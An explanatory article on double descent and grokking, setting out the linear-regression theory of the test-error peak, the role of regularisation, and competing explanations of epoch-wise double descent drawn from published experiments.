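# Grokking and double descent: how they are related as model size and training time vary

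## What are double descent and grokking?

Double descent and grokking are two patterns in how well machine-learning models perform on data they were not trained on. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows larger or trains for longer. In grokking, a neural network fits its training data early but does hardly better than guessing on new data until much later in training. Both patterns were surprising because statistics textbooks taught that a model that fits its training data perfectly will usually do badly on new data.

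### Basic terms

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, which passes its input through several layers of simple calculations, most of the parameters are weights, which set how strongly one quantity influences the next. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers, or labels, such as photographs labeled with the object they show. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce that error. One pass through all the training examples is called an epoch and usually takes many steps.

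Accuracy is the share of examples a model gets right, and error is the share it gets wrong. Loss is a finer measure of how wrong the model is, and training directly reduces it. For a model that chooses among several answers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right one. If that probability drops from 1% to 0.001%, the loss on the example rises from about 4.6 to 11.5, but the accuracy doesn't change because the model was wrong both times. A model's loss can therefore get much worse while its accuracy stays the same, which matters for reading the graphs of grokking.

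A model could reach a low training error simply by storing the answers. Researchers therefore hold back some examples, called test data (or validation data in some papers), and measure the model's error on those. A model generalises if it does well on the test data.

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, or nearly so. The interpolation threshold is the model size or training time at which this first happens. Interpolation seems riskiest when the data contain wrong labels, called label noise, because the model has to fit the mistakes too. Experimenters often add label noise deliberately by giving a fixed share of the training examples random incorrect labels before training starts. Weight decay works against interpolation by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so weights stay large only if the data keep pushing them away from zero.

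### The U-shaped curve

According to classical statistics, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. A model with too few parameters underfits, meaning that it cannot express the pattern in the data and does badly on both training and test data. A model with too many overfits, meaning that it learns accidents of the particular sample along with the pattern, so its test error rises while its training error keeps falling. The practical task is to choose the number of parameters that minimizes test error.

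*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with points from a cubic curve, each shifted by random noise. A straight line misses many of the points. A cubic polynomial predicts new points very well. As the degree rises further, the predictions get worse, and they are worst when the degree is just high enough for the polynomial to pass through every noisy point.

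On this view, interpolation is a warning sign. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook as saying that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". The same reasoning seemed to rule out very large models, since a network with far more parameters than training examples can fit almost any labels, even wrong ones.

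In practice, large image-recognition networks did better on new images than smaller ones did. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, cite AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters for 1.2 million training images, and the later VGG networks, which had more than 100 million parameters.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues proposed a single curve that combines both observations and called it double descent. Below the interpolation threshold, test error follows the U, and around the threshold it peaks. Past the threshold, every model fits the training data perfectly, but test error falls again as the models grow, typically to below the bottom of the U.

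Their clearest example uses 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model computes a number of random features of each image and learns only how much weight to give each feature, so its size is the number of features. With 10,000 features, one per training image, the model has just enough to fit the data, but it cannot classify new digits. As more features are added, its accuracy on new digits improves sharply and overtakes that of the best small model. Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks with one hidden layer and in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

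In the neural networks, the threshold lay at one parameter per example per class, or 40,000 parameters for 4,000 digits in ten classes. By the same rule, a dataset with a million images and a thousand classes could take a billion parameters to interpolate. AlexNet, with fifty parameters per image, might then still be on the classical side of the threshold, so comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples is a poor way to tell which side a model is on.

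The polynomials can show a second descent too. When Nakkiran and colleagues raised the degree to 1,000, the curve again passed through every noisy point, but it stayed close to the true cubic in between. (How close depends on the scaling of the polynomials. After a reader objected, the team tried another scaling and got a fairly smooth curve with sharp local spikes.)

Researchers observed the double descent curve before it had a name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989 experiments on a special form of linear regression. Belkin and colleagues suggest some reasons why it attracted so little notice. The peak is narrow, so a researcher who tries only a few model sizes can miss it. Practitioners also tend to use early stopping, which ends training once the error on held-out data stops improving, so their models may never reach interpolation.

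Nakkiran and colleagues added evidence from the networks that practitioners used at the time for image recognition and translation. They also found that model size is only one of several quantities that produce the double descent curve. When they trained a large network of fixed size, its test error fell, rose and fell again as the number of epochs increased. This is called epoch-wise double descent, to distinguish it from the model-wise double descent that appears as the number of parameters grows.

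"Deep Double Descent" puts model size and training time on one scale by defining the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit, on average, with a training error close to zero. In practice, the researchers counted any error up to 10% as close to zero, and said they had no principled way to choose that threshold. A larger network has a higher effective model complexity, and so does the same network after more epochs. The researchers conjectured that increasing the effective model complexity may raise test error when it is about equal to the number of training examples.

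The conjecture implies that training on more data can sometimes make a model worse. More examples usually lower the test error, but they are also harder to fit, so they move the interpolation threshold towards larger models. A network that is well past the threshold on a small dataset can be at the peak in test error on a larger one. Nakkiran and colleagues found such cases in translation, where some model sizes did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000.

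Nakkiran and colleagues saw double descent most clearly when the training data had label noise. Without label noise, test error often only plateaued around the threshold, though it still peaked in a few of their image and translation experiments. Early stopping usually removed the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping may be part of the reason why the peak is generally absent from studies of how large language and vision models improve with size.

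### Grokking

The word "grok" comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it means to understand something completely. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) applied it in *Grokking* to something they saw in small networks learning arithmetic.

Their best-known experiment uses division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic works like a clock, in this case one numbered 0 to 96, where counting returns to 0 after 96. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y on this clock. For instance, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 times 49 is 98, which is 1 on this clock. Since y cannot be 0, the complete division table has 97 times 96, or 9,312, entries. Power and colleagues picked half of them at random as training data and held out the rest.

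The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its digits or its place in the number order, so it could learn about a symbol only from the equations containing it. Power and colleagues compare filling in the table's empty squares from the filled ones to solving a Sudoku puzzle. The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. That is more than 80 parameters per training equation, enough for the network to memorise all the training equations easily.

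At first the network seemed to memorise. Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but there was very little sign of generalisation on the held-out half of the table until 100,000 steps. Test accuracy then began to climb, and was close to perfect at nearly 1,000,000 steps. At the batch size that Power and colleagues report for most of their runs, an epoch on this dataset takes about nine steps, so by then the network had gone through the same equations on the order of 100,000 times.

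Power and colleagues made this run deliberately extreme to show how late generalisation can begin. They switched off weight decay and allowed ten times their usual number of steps. Most of their other runs used weight decay, which helped more than anything else they tried. In a comparison on one task, it more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, relative to most of the alternatives.

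The delay also depends heavily on how much of the table is used for training. On a table of permutations of five objects, with around 25 to 30% of the entries used for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together. Grokking is thus typical of training sets only slightly larger than the smallest from which the network can generalise within the steps allowed.

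The networks did not always generalise. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, one of the more complicated formulas, the network only memorised the training data within the allotted steps, even when that data made up 95% of the table. Power and colleagues also added a form of label noise by swapping the answers of up to 3,000 training equations. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy every time. Up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalisation, but larger numbers did much more. The networks therefore had spare capacity to memorise exceptions, which makes it harder to explain why they ever find the rule.

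Later experiments make it unlikely that grokking is peculiar to arithmetic tables, which are an artificial setting. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in models that are not neural networks, including linear regression.

Grokking resembles double descent in that a model that fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data later does well, once it is larger or has trained for longer. The test loss in the division experiment also has the shape of double descent, rising from about 100 steps to about 100,000 and then falling again. Power and colleagues noted this when they first reported grokking, but thought that the two phenomena might be distinct. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argued in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*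 that the same learning dynamics produce both.

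## Why does test error peak and then fall as a model grows?

Model-wise double descent occurs even in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. Linear regression is simple enough that researchers have derived exact formulas for its expected test error. These formulas show that noise in the training labels raises test error most when the model has about as many features as training samples.

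### How linear regression amplifies noise

Suppose there are n training samples, each with d features. Each sample's label is a weighted sum of its features plus random noise with variance s². The model estimates the d true weights, so it has d parameters. It uses least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error on the training labels.

If d is smaller than n, the model has fewer weights than labels and generally cannot fit every label. If d equals n, exactly one set of weights fits every label, including the noise. If d is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights do. The interpolation threshold is therefore at d = n.

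Label noise causes larger errors in a model's weights when the training inputs vary little. For example, a model with one feature and one training sample estimates its weight by dividing the label by the feature. If the label is off by 0.5, the estimate is off by 0.25 when the feature is 2, but by 5 when the feature is 0.1.

With many features, the same division happens along many directions at once. Write the training inputs as a matrix X, with one row per sample and one column per feature. A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits X into a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each vᵢ is a direction in the space of features, perpendicular to all the others, and uᵢ describes how the samples are placed along it. The singular value σᵢ measures how widely the training inputs spread along vᵢ. If e is the list of noise terms in the n labels, the noise shifts the estimated weight along vᵢ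 by

(uᵢ · e) / σᵢ

The expected square of this shift is s²/σᵢ². If new inputs vary equally in all directions, the noise adds s² times the sum of the 1/σᵢ² terms to the test error. Even one singular value close to zero makes this sum very large.

*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why such a small singular value is likely near the threshold. Suppose each sample has three features and samples are added one at a time. The first sample gives the inputs some spread in one direction. The second probably overlaps partly with the first, so it adds less spread in a new direction. Only one direction is then left for the third sample, and its component along that direction is a single random number that may well be close to zero. Later samples add spread in that direction, so the smallest singular value grows again. If there are far more features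 than samples, each sample has plenty of unused directions, and every non-zero singular value stays well away from zero.

The same team checked this on three public datasets, on California housing, diabetes and life expectancy. They varied the number of samples instead of the number of features, since the ratio between the two is what matters. In all three, the test error spiked at the threshold, where the smallest non-zero singular value was lowest.

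### Which solution gradient descent finds

Past the threshold, infinitely many choices of weights fit the training data exactly, so the test error depends on which one the training algorithm reaches. The usual algorithm is gradient descent, which reduces the training loss step by step. In linear regression, each step changes the weights by a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain a linear combination of those inputs.

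Gradient descent from zero, with small enough steps, ends at the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any exact fit to the training data. This is because any other exact fit equals the one gradient descent finds plus a component perpendicular to every training input, which makes the weights larger without changing the predictions on the training data.

For example, take one training sample with two features, both equal to 1, and the label 2. The weights (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit it. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so from (0, 0) it arrives at (1, 1). The squares of these weights sum to 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3).

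Lafon and Thomas prove that gradient descent never changes any component of the initial weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs, so the final weights depend on the starting point.

### The expected error

The exact formulas come from Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. They assume that the features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Let B be the sum of the squared true weights, and let the excess error be the expected squared error on new data beyond s², the noise in new labels that no model could predict. The excess error is then

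- s²·d/(n − d − 1) if d is below n − 1
- B(1 − n/d) + s²·n/(d − n − 1) if d is above n + 1

The noise terms follow from the geometry above. When d ≥ n, the sum of the 1/σᵢ² equals the sum, over samples, of 1 divided by the sample's squared distance from the space spanned by the other samples. For Gaussian features, that squared distance is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard normal variables. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has mean 1/(k − 2) if k > 2 and infinite mean otherwise, so the n samples together contribute n/(d − n − 1) on average when d > n + 1. Below the threshold, the same argument with columns in place of rows gives d/(n − d − 1).

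The expected error is infinite at d = n − 1, n and n + 1. A single training run has a finite error, but extremely small singular values are common enough to make the average infinite.

The term B(1 − n/d) would remain even without noise, because n samples span only n of the d directions and the model can't learn about the rest. The minimum-norm solution puts zero weight on those other directions. On average, the spanned directions contain a share n/d of the squared true weights, so the model misses the remaining share, 1 − n/d.

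With 100 samples, s² = 0.25 and B = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Features (d) | Error from noise | Error from missed weights | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 110 | 2.78 | 0.09 | 2.87 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of 1. Near the threshold, least squares has a much higher excess error.

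The second descent happens because the noise does less harm as d grows. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the intuition that with more features, the model can spread the same fit over more weights, so each weight can be smaller. In the example, the squared norm of the fitted weights averages about 3.7 at 110 features, much more than the true value of 1, and falls to about 0.75 at 200.

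Hastie and colleagues also derived the limits of these formulas as n and d grow together in a fixed ratio. Independent features with mean zero, variance 1 and not too many extreme values lead to the same curve, so the peak doesn't depend on the features being Gaussian.

### When the largest model does best

In this example, the second descent lowers the excess error only to about 0.75, which is much worse than the error of a model with 50 features. Past roughly 200 features, the error rises slowly back towards 1, because the model misses more and more of the true weights.

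However, the table changes the task along with the model size. In each row, the label depends on all d features, and the model has access to all of them. The model with 10 features does so well because its label depends on only those 10. In practice, a small model usually lacks features that matter, and adding them gives it new information about the label.

Belkin and colleagues cover this case too. Suppose the label depends on 200 features, and the model uses a random subset of them. With the same n, s² and B as before, no model with fewer than 100 features has an excess error below 1. The excess error is about 1.8 with 50 features and becomes extremely large near the threshold. The model with all 200 features has an excess error of 0.75, so here the largest model does better than every small one. The features left out of a small model act as additional noise, because they affect the label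 in ways the model cannot represent.

Whether the largest model does best depends on how useful the first features are. Suppose instead that the squared true weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the model adds features in that order. A model with the 13 strongest features has an excess error of only about 0.09, while the full model has 0.75. Belkin and colleagues call this selection "prescient" because it requires knowing in advance which features are important. They argue that careful selection is closer to scientific work, and random selection to much of machine learning, where features are plentiful but individually weak.

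Hastie and colleagues studied intermediate cases, in which the model misses a gradually smaller share of the signal as features are added. If the signal is stronger than the noise and this share shrinks slowly enough, test error is lowest past the threshold.

They also describe a case that more closely resembles the results from neural networks. The label depends on a few hidden variables, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them, so every additional feature helps average out the measurement noise. Past the threshold, the error falls steadily and is lowest when features far outnumber samples. The minimum-norm solution does well here because the true weights lie along the directions in which the inputs vary most. In the table above, by contrast, the inputs vary equally in all directions, so the data don't indicate where the important weights are.

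### What removes the peak

Schaeffer and colleagues identified three conditions that have to hold together for the peak to appear:

- The training inputs vary a little, but not zero, in some direction, so one of the singular values is small.
- New inputs vary substantially in that same direction, so the badly estimated weight affects their predictions.
- Even the best possible linear model makes errors on the training labels, and these errors have a component along that direction.

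They then removed the conditions one at a time. In one experiment, they deleted the small singular values from the training inputs. In another, they removed from the test inputs the directions in which the training inputs barely vary. In a third, they replaced all the labels with a linear model's predictions, so that a perfect linear fit existed. Each change alone eliminated the peak, both in synthetic data and in the three real datasets. This is good evidence for the mechanism in linear regression, because the researchers changed the supposed causes directly instead of only observing that they coincide with the peak.

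The errors in the last condition need not be random, because a pattern that is too complicated for the model has the same effect as noise. For instance, Belkin and colleagues found an infinite peak in test error for a model that fits waves of different frequencies to noiseless labels. The peak occurs because the model lacks some of the frequencies.

The easiest condition to remove in practice is the small singular value. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, which replaces the factor 1/σ in the fitted weights with σ/(σ² + λ). The two factors are almost the same for large singular values, but when σ is close to zero, the new factor is also close to zero instead of huge.

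Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that the best choice of λ removes the peak entirely in some settings. For features like those in the table, the best λ is d·s²/B, so noisier labels call for a stronger penalty. In the limit of many samples, their formula gives an excess error of about 0.35 instead of 2.50 when d is 90% of n, and about 0.43 instead of 2.87 when d is 110% of n. They also varied model size on a single task by projecting Gaussian inputs onto a random d-dimensional subspace. In this setup, with the best λ for each size, expected error never rises as the model grows.

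Their experiments suggest that this holds more widely. They trained convolutional networks, a common type of image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With little or no weight decay, the test error showed double descent even without added label noise, but with the best weight decay for each model size, the error fell almost steadily as the models grew. No single strength of weight decay was best for all sizes, so a researcher who fixes one value and varies only the model size can still see a peak.

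The peak is therefore largely a sign of too little regularisation (measures such as weight decay that limit how closely a model fits its data or how erratic the fit is). In one example from Hastie and colleagues, the best ridge model has its lowest error near the threshold, where unpenalised least squares has its highest error. But a penalty does not always help. In their example with hidden variables, the best penalty strength λ shrinks to zero once there are enough features, because the minimum-norm solution already suppresses the noise well enough.

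### The same curve in neural networks

"Deep Double Descent" reports the best-known experiments on this peak in neural networks. Nakkiran and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. They gave 15% of the training images wrong labels. They varied the number of filters per layer, from very narrow networks up to the standard width of 64, and trained each network for 4,000 epochs. As the width increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which the networks could first fit nearly all the training labels, and fell again up to the standard width.

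Increasing label noise or training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images makes the training data harder to fit. Both changes also shifted the threshold and the peak together towards larger networks, which suggests that the peak doesn't depend only on the number of parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore described the peak's position in terms of effective model complexity, the largest number of samples that a training procedure can fit to near-zero training error. In linear regression without a penalty, this number is d. In a neural network, it depends on the architecture, the labels and the training time. Older measures of complexity, such as the VC dimension, do not depend on the labels, so they cannot be used to predict that the peak moves when label noise increases.

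The conjecture also applies to models far from the peak. If the effective model complexity is well below or well above the number of training samples, any change to the training procedure that increases this complexity should lower the test error. An increase might raise the test error only when the two numbers are about equal.

This hypothesis is hard to refute, as Nakkiran and colleagues partly acknowledge. They could not define "well below" or "well above", and they found that the width of the critical interval depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they did not fully understand. If the error rises somewhere unexpected, the interval may only be wider than assumed. Still, the peak appears where the hypothesis predicts in many experiments with different networks, datasets and training algorithms.

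*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that label noise makes the peak higher and moves it to larger models, and that a peak at the threshold does not always appear in deep learning. It attributes double descent to how complex the model is relative to the task.

The explanation from linear regression probably carries over to neural networks, at least in part. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the training data, so fitting even slightly wrong labels distorts the whole function. A larger network has many ways to fit the data, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels without distorting the function much elsewhere. In support of this, they found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped significantly near the threshold. Averaging cancels errors that differ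 from network to network, and an unstable fit produces errors of this kind.

Nakkiran and colleagues also argue that double descent does not require wrong labels. Suppose a deterministic rule changes the labels, but the rule is so complicated that they look random to the network. They expect the same double descent curve, even though a perfect predictor could undo the rule. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that errors need not be random, and it could explain why some networks show a peak without added label noise.

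The mathematics applies directly to neural networks only when the weights barely change during training. Hastie and colleagues point out that the network's output is then approximately a linear function of those changes. Training therefore amounts to linear regression with a fixed set of features. Most networks used in practice learn their features during training, which could alter the behavior considerably.

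*On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) shows that in linear regression, the smallest positive eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is closely related to the smallest non-zero singular value, controls the excess error of gradient descent. It conjectures that the same quantity, measured on the features in a neural network's intermediate layers, links model size to double descent. But this eigenvalue may not always follow model size as closely in a neural network as it does in linear regression.

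### Why more data can hurt

Linear regression also shows how more data can bring a model closer to the peak. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this by fixing the number of features and varying the number of samples. With 110 features and the same s² and B as before, the excess error is 0.76 with 50 samples and 2.87 with 100. The model needs 148 samples to do better than it did with 50.

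This happens because the extra samples use up the model's spare dimensions. With 50 samples, the model has 60 spare dimensions, and the minimum-norm solution can fit the noise with small weights. With 100 samples, it has only ten, so fitting the noise takes much larger weights. Once there are many more samples than features, the model can no longer fit all the noise, and the errors in different labels begin to average out.

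In neural networks, the harm from more data is usually milder. Nakkiran and colleagues found that training on four times as many CIFAR-10 images did not improve convolutional networks of certain sizes, though much smaller or larger networks did benefit. In translation, more data sometimes raised the test error, but they did not see this when they stopped training at the best moment.

Test error can also peak more than once. In an experiment on regularisation, Nakkiran and colleagues used 30 features, 15 of which had ten times the variance of the others. Without a penalty, the error peaked at around 15 samples, just enough to cover the 15 high-variance features, and again at 30. Using the best ridge penalty for each number of samples removed both peaks.

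They proved that for independent Gaussian features of equal variance, more data never raises the expected error if λ is optimal. They also constructed an exception with two features, one of which comes with much noisier labels. In that case, going from one sample to two raises the expected error even with the best λ, though by less than 1% in the version they analysed. The same penalty applies to both features, but the noisy one needs a much stronger penalty than the other.

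### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent theoretical work extends the linear analysis without changing its basic explanation. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) takes the noiseless wave model of Belkin, Hsu and Xu and derives its expected error with noisy labels, both for finite samples and in the limit. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) again proves double descent for Gaussian features, as a first step towards models that use a quantum system to compute their features. It notes that such purely random features are often of little practical use, and then relaxes one of its assumptions about them.

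Other papers treat the peak as less significant. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, and argues that it is neither new nor specific to deep learning. It also suggests that larger models generalise better after the peak because they may be compressible into a shorter description while fitting the training data about equally well. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* considers double descent largely irrelevant to practice, partly because the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models. But it credits double descent with inspiring new methods and prompting researchers to re-examine basic assumptions about why deep learning works.

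## Why can test error rise and then fall during training?

In epoch-wise double descent, the test error of a single network falls, rises and falls again as training continues. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this when they trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Small networks never fitted the training data, and their test error fell throughout. Medium-sized networks only just fitted the data by the end of training, and their test error followed a U-shaped curve, so stopping early would have been better. In large networks, test error peaked around when training error approached zero, then fell again. With 10% label noise, it could end up lower than at its first minimum.

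Researchers have proposed two main explanations. The complexity explanation is that longer training moves a network across the interpolation threshold, much as adding parameters does. The learning-speed explanation is that a network learns some features of the data much faster than others, and each group of features produces its own U-shaped curve in test error.

### Training time as complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues' complexity explanation is based on effective model complexity, the number of samples a training procedure can fit. After a few epochs, even a large network can fit only a few samples, so it behaves like a model that is too small. Later it can just about fit the whole training set, and its test error peaks. With more training, its effective complexity exceeds the number of training samples, and test error falls.

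This accounts for the results at all three sizes, because small networks never reach the threshold, medium-sized ones finish near it, and large ones pass it. It is less clear why the fit should improve after the threshold. On a model-wise curve, each point is a separate network, and a larger network has more ways to fit the same data. On an epoch-wise curve, the number of parameters is fixed, so a network that has fitted the noise badly would have to fit it differently to improve.

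Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised "Deep Double Descent" in the Alignment Newsletter, objected that, under the complexity explanation, gradient descent must first memorise the noise in a way that harms generalisation. Further training must then change the weights so that they memorise the same noise in a less harmful way. He found this implausible, though he could not rule it out.

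He also considered whether weight decay could cause such a change, perhaps because the training loss penalises confident mistakes so heavily that weight decay has little influence until the network has corrected them. Shah replied that a network can avoid confident mistakes by giving all ten classes equal probability, for a loss of about 2.3. The network should learn to do this very early, so weight decay should start to matter long before interpolation.

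His other argument is that weight decay alone cannot reduce the test error of a common type of network, in which scaling every weight by the same factor scales all the outputs equally. It shrinks every weight by the same factor, so it doesn't change which class scores highest. This is correct, but normal training also keeps reducing the loss on the data, and combining this with weight decay can change the network's answers.

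### Features learned at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed that epoch-wise double descent has nothing to do with a complexity threshold. They began with linear regression on far more samples than features, where the model can never fit all the noisy labels. Suppose feature i has variance vᵢ and true weight wᵢ, and gradient descent starts from zero with step size η. As before, n is the number of samples and s² is the variance of the label noise. After t steps, each feature contributes approximately this much to the expected test error:

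vᵢwᵢ²(1 − ηvᵢ)²ᵗ + (s²/n)(1 − (1 − ηvᵢ)ᵗ)²

The first term is the signal the model has not yet learned, which shrinks towards zero. The second is the error caused by noise, which grows towards s²/n. Their sum is a U-shaped curve. The larger vᵢ is, the sooner the curve reaches its minimum, because gradient descent learns high-variance features faster.

Heckel and Yilmaz illustrate this with two features. One has variance 1 and weight 1.5, and the other has variance 0.0225 and weight 10. Both matter equally for the labels, but the model learns the low-variance feature about 44 times more slowly. With a step size of 0.05 and very noisy labels (s²/n = 2), the formula gives these values:

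| Training steps | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 75 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Between steps 16 and 75, the total error rises because the model overfits the fast feature and has barely begun to learn the slow one. The error then falls as the model learns the slow feature, and rises again when the model overfits that feature too. With a step size about 44 times larger for the slow feature, both features' error curves would reach their minimum at step 15. The total error would then have a single minimum of 2.12, well below the 3.06 in the table.

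In this model, the harm from noise never decreases. Test error falls a second time only because the model learns useful signal late, so gradient descent doesn't have to find a better way to memorise the noise. Shah's objection therefore doesn't apply to the learning-speed explanation.

Heckel and Yilmaz also measured variance in a five-layer convolutional network. Variance is how much a network's predictions depend on the particular training sample. Studies of model-wise double descent usually find that variance rises and then falls as models grow, but in this network it kept rising throughout training. This counts against the complexity explanation, since we would expect variance to fall if the network found a less harmful way to fit the noise.

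Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, analysed a linear model with many features. A "teacher" computes each label as a weighted sum of hidden variables that all have the same variance. A "student" is trained to predict the labels, but its inputs are the hidden variables transformed by a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. The student learns the stretched directions quickly and the shrunk ones slowly. The ratio of the two scales, κ, determines how much the speeds differ.

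With a very large number of features, the student's test error is

½(1 + Q − 2R)

R measures how well the student's weights align with the teacher's, and Q is the squared size of the student's weights, adjusted for the stretching. Both start at zero and would equal 1 for a perfect student. Fitting the signal raises both R and Q, but fitting noise raises only Q. The test error rises whenever Q grows more than twice as fast as R.

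With κ = 100,000, the student takes so long to learn the slow features that it practically never does. Its test error falls and then rises to a plateau, as in ordinary overfitting. With smaller values of κ, the test error starts out the same way but falls again once the student learns the slow features.

Test error can rise even when all the labels are correct, because the slow features' influence on the labels acts as noise until the student learns those features. Missing features have the same effect in a linear model that is too small.

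Pezeshki and colleagues also found that stopping training after t steps has approximately the same effect as a ridge penalty proportional to 1/t. Training for longer weakens this implicit penalty and lets the model fit more of the data, which is close to what Nakkiran and colleagues meant by rising complexity. The two explanations are therefore partly compatible, since longer training can increase complexity while the learning speeds of different features determine whether test error rises and then falls.

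To compare their theory with a real network, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise and varied the weight decay. Strong weight decay prevented overfitting, intermediate weight decay gave a U-shaped test error curve, and weak weight decay gave double descent. Their linear model showed the same three patterns. However, this agreement doesn't favor the learning-speed explanation over others, because strong weight decay also limits how many samples a network can fit.

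### Experiments that remove the peak

Experiments that change learning speeds directly are better evidence. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a two-layer network on noiseless data from a linear rule. With the same step size for both layers, the test error showed double descent. A much smaller step size for the second layer removed the peak and lowered the test error.

They then tried this on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In the five-layer convolutional network, their calculations at the start of training suggested that the last layer would learn much faster than the others. Reducing the last layer's step size eliminated double descent and lowered the minimum test error reached during training. In a ResNet-18, they eliminated double descent by reducing the step sizes in the second half of the layers.

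Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, tested the learning-speed explanation by removing features that they expected to be slow. They split the training images of CIFAR-10 into principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much they vary across the images. The largest components mostly capture broad shapes and the smaller ones finer detail. When they kept only the 100 largest, which account for 90% of the variance, epoch-wise double descent disappeared. The network could still fit the training images, but its test error was worse because the deleted detail had been useful. (They left the test images unchanged, so some of the damage may also come from training on blurred images and testing on sharp ones.)

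In another experiment, they tried to skip the slow part of training. They trained a ResNet-18 normally up to a given epoch, then replaced the weights of its last layer with an approximation of the values those weights would reach after unlimited training, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. This eliminated double descent at every level of label noise they tried, from 0 to 40%. Test error was lower than with normal training when there was label noise, and about the same when there was none.

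These interventions favor the learning-speed explanation. They indicate that a network can gain the ability to fit its training data without a peak in test error, so crossing that threshold is not enough to cause one. The linear example with two features suggests that crossing it is not necessary either, because that model shows double descent without ever fitting its training data exactly. The complexity explanation may still predict roughly when a peak occurs in a network trained on wrong labels, but it doesn't explain why changing how fast a few layers learn removes the peak.

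Stephenson and Lee go further and call their last-layer experiment a counterexample to the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues. That claim is too strong, because the hypothesis states only that test error might rise near the threshold. Their procedure also changes more than speed, because the replacement weights come from a least-squares fit with about 500 features to 50,000 images. That fit may average out some wrong labels that normal training would memorise.

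It is also unclear which parts of a network learn slowly. Heckel and Yilmaz removed the peak by slowing down the last layer, while Stephenson and Lee removed it by moving the last layer straight to its final state. Both results suggest that timing matters. But Stephenson and Lee cite earlier findings that the first layers settle quickly and the last ones keep learning, which is roughly the opposite of what Heckel and Yilmaz calculated for their convolutional network.

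The amount of label noise also affects whether test error rises and then falls, and which minimum is lower. In a ResNet-18 of standard width, Stephenson and Lee found no epoch-wise double descent below 2.5% label noise. Between 2.5 and 5%, test error was lowest at the end of training. At 10%, the first minimum was lower, so early stopping worked better. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the second minimum was lower at 10%, so the noise level at which early stopping becomes better probably depends on the training setup. Stephenson and Lee's linear model also has two such noise thresholds, although they assumed that noise affects only the fast features.

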